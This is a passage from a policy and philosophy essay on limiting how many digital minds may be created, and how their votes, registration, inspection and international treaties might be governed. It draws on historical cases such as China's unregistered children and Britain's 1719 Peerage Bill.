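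A sponsor's guilt doesn't rebut the charge of injustice in either case. The better defence is Bostrom and Shulman's second reason, limiting the damage. A state may quarantine someone who caught a dangerous disease through no fault of their own. Because the purpose is to protect other people, the quarantine should be as comfortable as possible and last no longer than the danger. Suspending the votes of 5 million like-minded copies is easier to justify this way than as a penalty, but only if the suspension ends. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs whose goals turn out to conflict with ours may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public. That argument seems at least as good for unlicensed minds.

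The Texas ruling also leaves more room for a temporary measure than its language suggests. The US Supreme Court stressed that a child who misses school suffers for life, and missing two elections is a much smaller loss. But the justices also described the vote as the guardian of all other rights, and a group that can't vote may lose its other rights too. The ruling left the children in Texas unable to vote and still under threat of deportation.

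Some copies may not be innocent in the way a child is. The chairman agreed to the billionaire's plan, and copies made after that remember agreeing to it. We hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and Bostrom and Shulman extend this idea to related AI instances, which can be more alike than one person is at 20 and at 60. If they are right, a copy that remembers agreeing is more like an adult who crossed the border illegally than like that adult's child. But a copy made from a backup older than the plan has no such memory, and neither does a copy of a worker whose employer copied her without asking.

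Even for the guilty copies, one decision would lead to 5 million punishments. A long prison sentence for each would be grotesque, whereas suspending their votes mainly takes away what the crime was meant to gain. Suspension may also be the only effective deterrent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, so the law may have to thwart the goal itself or target whoever made them. A fanatic willing to be imprisoned or deleted to win an election has no reason to make copies that can't vote in it.

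### China's unregistered children

China's one-child policy shows what can happen when a state limits births and then treats the extra children as if they didn't exist. A Chinese citizen needs a *hukou*, or household registration, to use most public services and get other identity documents. *China's Missing Children* (Vortherms, 2019) reports that about 13 million people, or 1 per cent of the population, didn't have one. *Going the Last Mile on Hukou Reform* (Caixin, 2016) reports that a government commission found that 60 per cent of them, nearly 8 million, were born in breach of the policy. Their families had hidden the births to avoid large fines.

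According to Vortherms, these people didn't get free schooling or state immunisations as children, and as adults they couldn't register a marriage, work for the state or receive a share of village land. The South China Morning Post's *The battle of China's invisible children* describes the case of Li Xue, who lived in Beijing for 23 years without ever attending school.

Local officials often made things worse, because their promotion depended partly on keeping birth figures low. In a 1991 survey that Vortherms cites, 72 per cent of rural communities and 66 per cent of urban ones reported compulsory delays in registering children born outside the plan. Three years earlier, a national notice had forbidden local governments to add such conditions, according to *The Challenges Faced by Unregistered Individuals in China's Household Registration System* (2025).

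The policy was only one cause of children going unregistered. Vortherms analysed records of more than 2.5 million children in the 2000 census and found that having a migrant mother mattered much more than being born outside the plan. About 8 per cent of migrants' children had no registration, compared with 1 per cent of local mothers' children. But parents who hid a child from the registry probably hid it from the census too, so these data understate the policy's effect. The 2010 census missed at least 11.6 million children born since 2000, and Fortune's *China's data collectors discover they missed 11.6 million children* (2021) attributes this partly to the policy.

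On 9 December 2015, the government announced that everyone should be able to register regardless of family-planning limits, as China Daily's *Top 10 policy changes in China in 2015* (2015) reported. By the end of 2019, more than 13 million people had done so, and in 2021 China abolished the fines for extra births. These changes came too late for people of Li Xue's age to attend school.

China has no competitive national elections, so its experience provides little evidence about votes. It does suggest that the forum commenter's two outcomes can occur together, since millions of people lacked basic rights and many of them were in hiding. The threat to the children didn't stop millions of parents, though nobody knows how many more would have broken the rules without it.

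A limit on digital minds could lead sponsors and officials to behave as these parents and officials did. If registering a mind exposes its sponsor to a fine, the sponsor will hide the mind, so an unlicensed mind must be able to register itself without the sponsor's help or money. If officials' careers depend on staying within the quota, they will be tempted to leave unlicensed minds off the register, even if the law requires them to be included.

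### Suspending the vote and nothing else

The mixed rule that wrongs unlicensed minds least, while still deterring sponsors, would give them from their first day every right except the vote. They could own property, go to court, leave their sponsor and refuse deletion. They could not vote in the next two national elections but would have full votes after that. Counting elections avoids choosing between calendar time and time as the mind experiences it. If elections came every four years, the chairman's copies would miss next week's election and the one after, and first vote eight years from now.

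A sponsor that created minds without permission would have to pay for their support, up to everything it owned, and would also face the ordinary criminal penalties. The minds' other rights may deter firms more, though. A company gains very little from illegally copying its best accountant if each copy can keep its wages or leave to work for a competitor. These rights wouldn't deter a company that made minds too compliant to leave, so the law would also need heavy fines.

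The suspension should apply only to mass copying, which is the case Bostrom and Shulman had in mind. If two digital minds have one child without a permit, there is no such danger. The child should get the vote when a licensed child would, and its parents could pay a fine small enough not to leave the child poor. To stop sponsors from disguising a large bloc as many small breaches, the authority would have to count all unlicensed copies of each original together, whoever made them.

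Five million votes arriving on a known date would still tempt people to create minds without permission. The copies could instead return to the electorate gradually, in an order drawn by lot, each using a place in the quota for new minds. If half of the roughly 2 million places a year under the 1 per cent cap on growth went to returning copies, all 5 million would have the vote within 13 years of their creation. Law-abiding people who wanted to create minds would unfairly have to wait longer for a permit, but minds that already exist and can't vote have a stronger complaint.

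A gradual return gives copies time to develop different opinions, though it can't make them do so. If the billionaire had secretly built in loyalty to the party, all 5 million would eventually vote as he wished, and the rule could at most delay this and take his money.

It also works only for moderately sized breaches. A human child waits 18 years to vote, and it would be hard to justify making an unlicensed mind wait longer. With 1 million copies returning each year from the eighth year on, the country could absorb about 10 million within that time. If a sponsor made 5 billion, the last of them would wait 5,000 years, which is effectively permanent exclusion. The legislature would then have to let the copies take over or limit the weight of their votes indefinitely, so it would need to stop illegal copying long before the number of copies grew that large.

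## Who would set and enforce the limits

Somebody would have to set the quota. The obvious people to do it are existing voters, who would then be choosing the future electorate. They aren't neutral, since every new voter would dilute their votes.

Political parties would care most about how new digital minds would vote. If most leaned towards party A, A would argue for a generous quota and its rival, B, for a tiny one, and both would find principles to support their position.

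After several changes of government, the electorate would have moved a long way towards A. Whenever A governs, it can raise the quota, and the minds it admits keep their votes for good. When B returns to power, it can stop further admissions, but it can't decently remove the voters A has added.

### Why a vote can't settle who votes

Before a referendum could choose the number, somebody would have to decide who takes part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that even a properly held vote is democratic only if the right group holds it. His example is a treaty to end the conflict in Northern Ireland. A Unionist might want a referendum in Northern Ireland alone or across the United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would say that either boundary rigged the result. Both could be sincere democrats.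 A preliminary vote on who should vote doesn't help, because somebody must decide who takes part in that one too, and so on without end. The political philosopher David Miller, in Bowman's collection, writes that a democracy with boundaries can't be "democratic all the way down".

The political theorists Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl concluded that democratic theory can't solve this problem. Arrhenius disagrees, because he distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal. We can't use the method to decide who should take part in it, but we can use the ideal. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004), an earlier version of his argument, bases that ideal on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Suppose the United States lets its citizens choose between a nuclear test whose fallout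 would harm Americans and one whose fallout would harm only Mexicans. Even if a huge majority chooses the second and the votes are counted honestly, the Mexicans should have had a say.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote in it is circular when applied to a quota, because who should vote depends on the result of the vote. A quota of 100 million would affect the 100 million minds created under it more than anyone else, but those minds would never exist if the quota were set at zero.

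The vote could include every mind that any result might create, with proxies voting for those minds. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius considers "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to the total view of population ethics. In that case, the proxies for possible minds would decide the outcome before any existing voter was heard. It makes more sense to restrict the vote to beings who exist when it takes place, including any digital minds already running.

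Miller rejects two common responses to the boundary problem. One is to keep existing boundaries because any others would be just as arbitrary. The other is to treat every boundary as permanently open to challenge by the people outside it. He recommends choosing units that promote political equality and solidarity among their members. This test seems to favour creation limits, though he isn't writing about digital minds. Unequal votes violate political equality, and a quota could admit newcomers slowly enough for everyone to get used to being fellow citizens.

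If no digital minds exist yet, humans have to set the first quota by themselves. They can make it less arbitrary by giving it an expiry date, so that the electorate it produces votes on the next one.

### The queen's twelve new peers

Britain once had to decide whether to limit the creation of new voters in the House of Lords. In late 1711, Queen Anne's chief minister, the earl of Oxford, was trying to end a long war with France, but the opposition Whigs repeatedly defeated him in the Lords. According to *By God my Lord, if you can bear this* (Eagles 2018), Oxford found the bishops and the Scottish peers unreliable, and he struggled to rally even the poor lords whom the government paid for their votes. He asked the queen to create a dozen new peers, and she reluctantly agreed.

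Two of the twelve new peers were heirs to earldoms who took their seats early, and one was Oxford's son-in-law. Nine received their titles on New Year's Day 1712, and officials wrote the hour on each document, from seven in the morning until four in the afternoon, to settle their order of rank. The next day, all twelve took their seats and helped the government win a vote to adjourn. The vote was not on the peace, but it was the government's first significant victory. The earl of Wharton, a Whig, mocked the twelve for voting together by asking whether this new "jury" would speak one by one or through a foreman. Copies of a digital mind would be even more likely to vote alike.

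In 1719 the Whigs, now in power under a new king, George I, proposed a quota on new peerages. According to the *Account of the Peerage Bill*, the duke of Somerset told the Lords that they had to stop anyone from creating a crowd of peers "to serve a present purpose". Under the bill, the king could create six more peerages. After that, apart from royal princes, he could create a new peer only when an old title died out. The bill would also have replaced the 16 Scottish peers who sat by election with 25 who sat by inheritance.

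The ministers had selfish reasons too. The Prince of Wales, who would one day be king, opposed them. Jones's *Peerage Bill* says the bill was meant to protect the ministers from impeachment once he took the throne, and to preserve the social position of existing peers. The king supported it, though it would have reduced his own power, and it passed easily in the Lords.

The House of Commons debated the bill for eight hours, and British History Online's *First Parliament of George I* reproduces the record. James Craggs, speaking for the bill, argued that only a good king would give up such a dangerous power, so Parliament should accept while it had the chance. Another supporter, Hampden, thought a cap would weaken the lords, because they drew their strength from a steady supply of rich recruits.

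The leading opponent was Robert Walpole, a Whig who had fallen out with the ministers. He complained that under the bill a commoner could reach high honour only through "the Winding-Sheet of an old decrepit Lord". He also mocked Lord Stanhope, one of the bill's authors, for wanting to shut the door behind him after recently becoming a peer himself. The Tory Sir John Packington said he had no wish to be a lord, but he had a son who might. The Commons rejected the bill by 269 votes to 177.

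It failed largely because the people it would have shut out had votes in the Commons. Minds that don't exist yet have no votes, so a quota on digital minds would pass much more easily. The greater risk is that existing voters would make the quota too strict.

The essayist Sir Richard Steele, another Whig who opposed the bill, noticed that it was meant to prevent mass creations of peers but would itself immediately add 25 Scottish lords and 8 English ones. He paraphrased the offer as a promise to make no more peers if Parliament allowed this many now. A party could do the same with a quota on digital minds by filling most of the places with its own supporters and then voting to close the list. To prevent this, the law should take effect before anyone has created digital voters in large numbers, and it should limit each sponsor from the first day.

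Steele also thought the power to create peers was a useful threat, because a fixed body of lords could plot against everyone else, knowing that nobody could outnumber them. Later events support him. Black notes in *Changing the House of Lords* that governments again used the creation of peers, or the threat of it, to get the Reform Act of 1832 passed. In 1911, according to the Journal of Liberal History, George V promised to create more than 200 peers if the Lords rejected a bill that would reduce their power to block laws, and they passed it. Britain never capped the number of peers. It reduced what their votes could do, which is closer to a limit on voting weight. That hardly wronged the lords, who had no good claim to a veto over everyone else, but a digital citizen has a much stronger claim to an equal vote.

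One safeguard in 1711 was that new peers might not stay loyal. Steele pointed out that a king who makes a peer may be making a permanent opponent, since the peer can vote as he likes. Eagles likewise says that nobody knew whether Oxford could keep his new allies loyal. This safeguard would be weaker for digital minds, because a sponsor who copies a party chairman has much less reason to doubt the copies' loyalty.

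### Who should choose the number

A legislature could adjust a quota quickly as it learned how digital minds behaved, but the party in power would be tempted to raise the quota to create supporters, as Oxford did. The law could delay any increase until after the next two elections, much as the US Constitution delays changes to congressional pay until after an election. This would stop a government from using an increase to win re-election, though a patient party could still build a permanent advantage.

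An independent commission, like those many democracies use to draw electoral districts, would be less partisan. It could count digital minds, issue permits and work out which companies share an owner, which are all jobs for experts. But expertise can't settle how far newcomers should dilute existing votes, and if a commission had to decide that, the parties would fight over who sat on it.

The number could instead go into the constitution, where a bare majority couldn't change it. This risks letting people who know very little about digital minds bind their descendants. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific and permanent choices early on, particularly ones that might remove the will to reverse them. A cap on growth is safer in this respect than a fixed human share. If amending the constitution took two thirds of all voters, under the cap of 1 per cent a year described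 earlier, humans could no longer amend it alone after about 41 years. After about 110 years, digital minds could amend it without any human support.

The least bad arrangement is probably a constitutional cap on growth, administered by a commission, that expires after about twenty years. Everyone enfranchised at that point would vote on whether to renew it. The constitution should also specify what happens if the vote fails, because letting the cap lapse would allow unlimited copying, and letting it continue indefinitely would mean it never really expired. Extending the old cap for a few years and then voting again would avoid both problems.

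Digital minds that already exist should have full votes on renewal. They would not necessarily vote for a larger quota. Some would want descendants, but new copies would also compete for their jobs and dilute their votes, so others might follow Lord Stanhope in trying to keep newcomers out. The law could also require a separate majority among digital minds, to protect them from a human majority. But with 2 million digital voters and 200 million human ones, each digital mind would then have about a hundred times as much influence over the quota as a human. That would be hard to defend in a system built to keep votes equal.

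In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) raise the more radical possibility that humans and artificial persons should not share a constitution, but relate to each other as separate peoples do. If each group elected its own government, no number of copies could outvote humans in a human election. A sponsor could still make enough copies to outvote the other digital minds in theirs. The two groups would also need a joint body to divide the land and electricity they both use. If there were 200 million humans and 10 billion digital minds, and that body gave each group equal power, each digital mind would have a fiftieth of a human's weight, so the arrangement would in effect limit the weight of digital minds' votes.

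### Disagreement about whether anyone is there

All these schemes assume the public accepts that there are digital minds to count. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* instead predicts confusion and deep disagreement, and finds that experts and the public are already divided. *AI and Consciousness* lists several prominent researchers, among them the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender, who think conscious AI is far off if it is possible at all. Experts also disagree about what consciousness depends on, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). A computer could be conscious if consciousness depends on the pattern of computation, but even a perfect emulation of a brain might feel nothing if consciousness depends on some physical feature of living brains.

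*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, a Google DeepMind paper by Bales and Gabriel (2026), treats disagreement about AI consciousness as a political problem. Bales and Gabriel expect that some people will form emotional bonds with AI systems and so come to believe they are conscious, while others will find the idea absurd. They think a society can handle this disagreement well through continuing public deliberation. It might find an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Failing that, it might reach a compromise that gives every side something.

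People who disagree about whether digital minds are conscious could still support a strict limit on creating systems with a plausible claim to a vote. A woman who is sure that her digital companion is conscious might support it because she doesn't want anyone to mass-produce minds like her companion and treat them as second-class citizens. Her neighbour, who thinks the companion is just an appliance, might support it because he doesn't want machines to vote. A creation limit is therefore a good candidate for an overlapping consensus.

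There is some sign of this already. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote and a wide range of political and civil organisations have endorsed, says that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". But it also says that AI systems must never receive legal personhood, and the woman and her neighbour would disagree about that. Once a mind exists, she wants it to have a full vote and he wants it to have none. The natural compromise is a fraction of a vote, but the mind has no part in that bargain and ends up with less than an equal say.

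Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation can be slow and hard to sustain. That is a serious problem if the population of digital minds can double in weeks. A temporary ban would give people time to deliberate. When Caviola and Saad asked experts about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, opinion was mixed but leaned slightly in favour.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would rather not rely on consciousness. They use the philosopher John Rawls's political idea of a person as someone who has a sense of justice and can form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI could have both abilities without feeling anything. They don't think today's systems have them, partly because their behaviour is so inconsistent, but they think future systems might. People could recognise such abilities from behaviour over time, without agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

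They also object on liberal grounds to testing for sentience. No human can prove to every sceptic that she feels anything, and making her try before she could vote would insult her. They think the same is true of an AI that seems as reasonable and independent as we are.

This approach would make a register of voters easier to defend, but it would also make the copying problem worse. Beings that need no inner life might be cheaper to build than conscious ones, and more of them would qualify. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recognise that "one person, one vote" depends on being able to count persons, and they see no clear answer to how many there are in a system that can split into copies and merge them again. They conclude that we can't choose whether to respect persons once they exist, only whether to create them.

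That conclusion suits a system of licences. A regulator could examine a new design once, before the sponsor multiplied it, and the minds made from it would not have to take an exam to keep their votes, although someone would still have to examine the first one.

### Looking inside private computers

Whoever sets the limit, someone must be able to detect when a sponsor breaks it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their reasons go beyond elections, because someone could create a mind on a computer in a locked room and imprison it, torture it, copy it against its will or kill it without anyone outside knowing. They compare the inspectors they have in mind to the services that protect children from abuse at home.

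Searching computers for crimes threatens privacy, and one proposed safeguard is to use a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report whether any crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of the search. Its source code could be public, so that the owner and the state could both check how it worked. A human police officer who searches a house can't choose to forget any love letters they found, so in this respect a digital search could be less intrusive.

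The scheme still depends on what counts as a crime. An inspector that reported only whether it had found an unlicensed mind would reveal very little, but a government that later added sedition to the list of crimes could use the same inspectors and equipment to search every private computer in the country for it. The public would also need to know that the inspectors were running the published code.

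A computer search would be more intrusive for a digital citizen than for a human. She thinks on her computer, so an inspector with full access could read her mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept that some rules may have to apply even inside a mind, because a sufficiently capable AI could create and abuse other minds within its own thoughts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's objection to examining citizens' inner lives applies fully to such inspections. One partial answer is to give each licensed mind a certificate that the inspector can check without searching further, and to search in depth only when a large program has no certificate.

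The state would also need about 114,000 inspectors, working round the clock at human speed, to spend one hour a year on each of a billion computers. If the inspectors are persons, they need votes and places in the quota, and the state that made them would be a sponsor like any other. Their makers would also have to consider whether a mind could reasonably accept having part of its memory erased after every job.

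A determined sponsor could try to hide digital minds from inspectors, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that cryptography might make some things easier to conceal. Programs can already run on encrypted data, so that even someone with full access to the machine can't tell what it is doing. At present this takes far more computing power than running the program openly, so a sponsor who hid minds this way would use more hardware and electricity, which are harder to hide.

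### What a power meter can show

Watching hardware from outside would be much less intrusive than searching it, but how well it would work depends on how much power a mind needs. If a mind cost 1,000 dollars a year to run, all of it spent on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 4 million copies would draw about 4.6 gigawatts. That is as much as four or five large nuclear reactors produce, and too much to hide. If a mind cost 10 dollars a year, the copies would draw about 46 megawatts, which one ordinary data centre could supply. Divided among a thousand buildings, this would be 46 kilowatts each, less than many supermarkets use.

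Chips can provide more information than a power meter. A government could require manufacturers to record who buys their most powerful chips, and require the chips to report their location and how many are working together. Data centre owners know which customers rent their machines and for how long. An authority could use such records to find most large computing sites and notice when one grew suddenly.

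None of this would show whether the chips were running digital minds, or how many. A thousand emulated minds running at human speed could produce the same load as one running a thousand times faster, or as a weather forecast. In 2021, police in the English Midlands raided a building whose heat and power use suggested a cannabis farm, and found computers mining bitcoin. Monitoring of this kind gives inspectors a reason to enter a building, but they would still need to check what the computers were running.

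Even full access might not settle how many minds there are, since one AI model can hold thousands of conversations at once on the same chips. An engineer could describe every step of the computation and still not know whether to count one mind, thousands or none. So the law would have to set a rule for counting. The simplest rule would count minds that apply to vote rather than programs that run, and would leave the philosophical questions open.

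### The powers that exist in late 2026

Nobody has built a system for limiting digital minds. When Caviola and Saad published their survey in 2025, they knew of no government with a plan for the arrival of digital minds. But some of the tools a licensing authority would need already exist for other purposes.

OpenAI has a central system that can halt its own models soon after an order to stop. If a digital mind ran only on one company's machines, a similar system could stop unauthorised copying almost at once. It would have to pause new copies without deleting them. But it would not stop a company from making copies it wanted unless a regulator could give the order.

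Limits would be harder to enforce on models that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have a model's file, no central authority can shut down every copy. If a company published a file from which anyone could start a digital mind, everybody with enough hardware could become a sponsor, so a quota would have to cover releasing such a file as well as running it. The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best models that companies keep to themselves, so a creation limit that only the leading laboratories obeyed might hold for only a few months before a downloadable system caught up.

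Governments have some power over the companies. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their makers. The US government has an officially voluntary arrangement for seeing the most advanced models before release, and has used export controls to make a company withdraw models. Officials use these powers against dangers such as cyberattacks. They don't count digital minds or their copies, and a model could be harmless in every way the rules now cover and still be used to create many voters. But a legislature that wanted a licensing system would have officials who know the companies and have some experience restricting them.

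### A country that exports its citizens

A quota in one country doesn't bind another. Suppose a country of 10 million people lets anyone create as many digital minds as they like and gives each a passport. Within a few years it has 500 million digital citizens. Many of them apply to move to a neighbouring country with 200 million voters, where new digital minds can add only 1 per cent, or 2 million voters, to the electorate in the first year.

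A digital mind could cross a border as fast as a file, without border guards detecting it. It couldn't vote on arrival, since most countries make immigrants wait years for citizenship. But if Freeport's neighbour admitted all 500 million minds and made them citizens after five years, they would then outnumber its other voters. Letting them stay without ever offering them citizenship would create the caste of permanent outsiders that Walzer condemned. The neighbour would therefore have to limit entry as well as creation, and count each immigrant mind against the same quota as a newly created one. At 2 million a year, admitting everyone from Freeport would take 250 years.

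That may be hard on the applicants, but most of them would still have lives and votes at home. The neighbour would face a much worse choice if Freeport threatened to switch off anyone it couldn't export. The neighbour could pay 5 billion dollars a year, or 10 dollars each, to keep all 500 million running where they were. This would save them without changing any election, but it would also reward the threat, and Freeport could make another 500 million the following year.

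A union of states with free movement couldn't rely on border controls. Citizens of the European Union who live in another member state can vote there in local elections and in elections to the European Parliament. If Freeport were a member, its neighbours' quotas would do almost nothing to limit the number of digital voters in those elections, so the union would need a common quota.

Freeport could harm other countries even if none of its citizens moved. They could work online for foreign firms and push down wages abroad. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that a society with access to unclaimed resources, especially in space, could use fast-growing populations of robots and digital minds to far outgrow its rivals and eventually leave them powerless. A neighbour that feared this would be under pressure to abandon its quota. Weight limits have an advantage here, because a country that reduced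 the voting weight of digital minds could let their number grow as fast as Freeport's without losing control of its elections.

For creation limits to survive this competition, the main countries would probably have to agree on them. A few countries might be enough, since Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, to make most digital minds during the first decade. Some also mentioned production in oceans, in space or in outsourced locations, and a strict treaty would make those places more attractive.

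Each country would suspect the others of cheating. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could enforce agreements with "treaty bots", AI systems built to carry out the terms. The two sides could design one together so that both understood it. If one side was much better at programming, it might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. To prevent this, the weaker side could design the bot and let the stronger side inspect it, provided the weaker side could build a good enough one. For many purposes, the bot would need at least human-level intelligence. It might therefore be a digital mind too, designed to care about little besides the treaty, in which case its makers would owe it the same consideration as any other digital mind.

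### What an electoral register can do

Weight limits seem much easier to enforce, because a mind that wants to vote has to come forward, so nobody needs to search private computers for it. A registrar could give each voter a secret digital key and accept only one vote per key. A mind that copied itself would also copy its key, so the original and its copies would share one vote. They would have to agree on how to cast it or ask the registrar to divide it.

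A dishonest sponsor would therefore present its copies as unrelated minds and ask for a new key for each. If this worked for 4 million copies of a party chairman, they would have 4 million votes instead of one. Comparing their files would expose recent copies, but not a mind that the sponsor had trained from scratch to share the chairman's opinions, since its file might look nothing like his. Engineers already train AI models to imitate the answers of other models. To catch such minds, the registrar would want to know who made each mind, when and from what. A licensing authority would collect the same information, so an effective weight limit would need much of the paperwork of a creation limit.

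A good creation limit also needs a ceiling on copies of each original, and that ceiling has the same weakness, but an overall quota limits the damage. If the registrar under a splitting rule can't recognise disguised relatives, a sponsor can keep adding them indefinitely. Under a quota of 100 million, the total stays within 100 million even if the authority is wrong about which minds are related.

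A creation limit can also use the register, because a hidden mind without a key can't vote even if the police never find it. The danger is a sponsor who secretly makes billions of minds and later demands votes for them. That would take a great deal of hardware, so to protect elections the state would have to watch large computing sites but could mostly leave homes alone.

If Bostrom and Shulman are right that somebody must check whether digital minds are being mistreated, a country would need inspectors whether it limited the number of minds or the weight of their votes. The number of inspectors would depend on the number of minds. At one hour a year for each mind, 100 million minds with full votes would need about 11,400 inspectors working round the clock, while ten billion minds with a hundredth of a vote each would need 1.14 million. Under a weight limit, the state would not have to look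 for extra minds, but in this example it would have a hundred times as many to protect.
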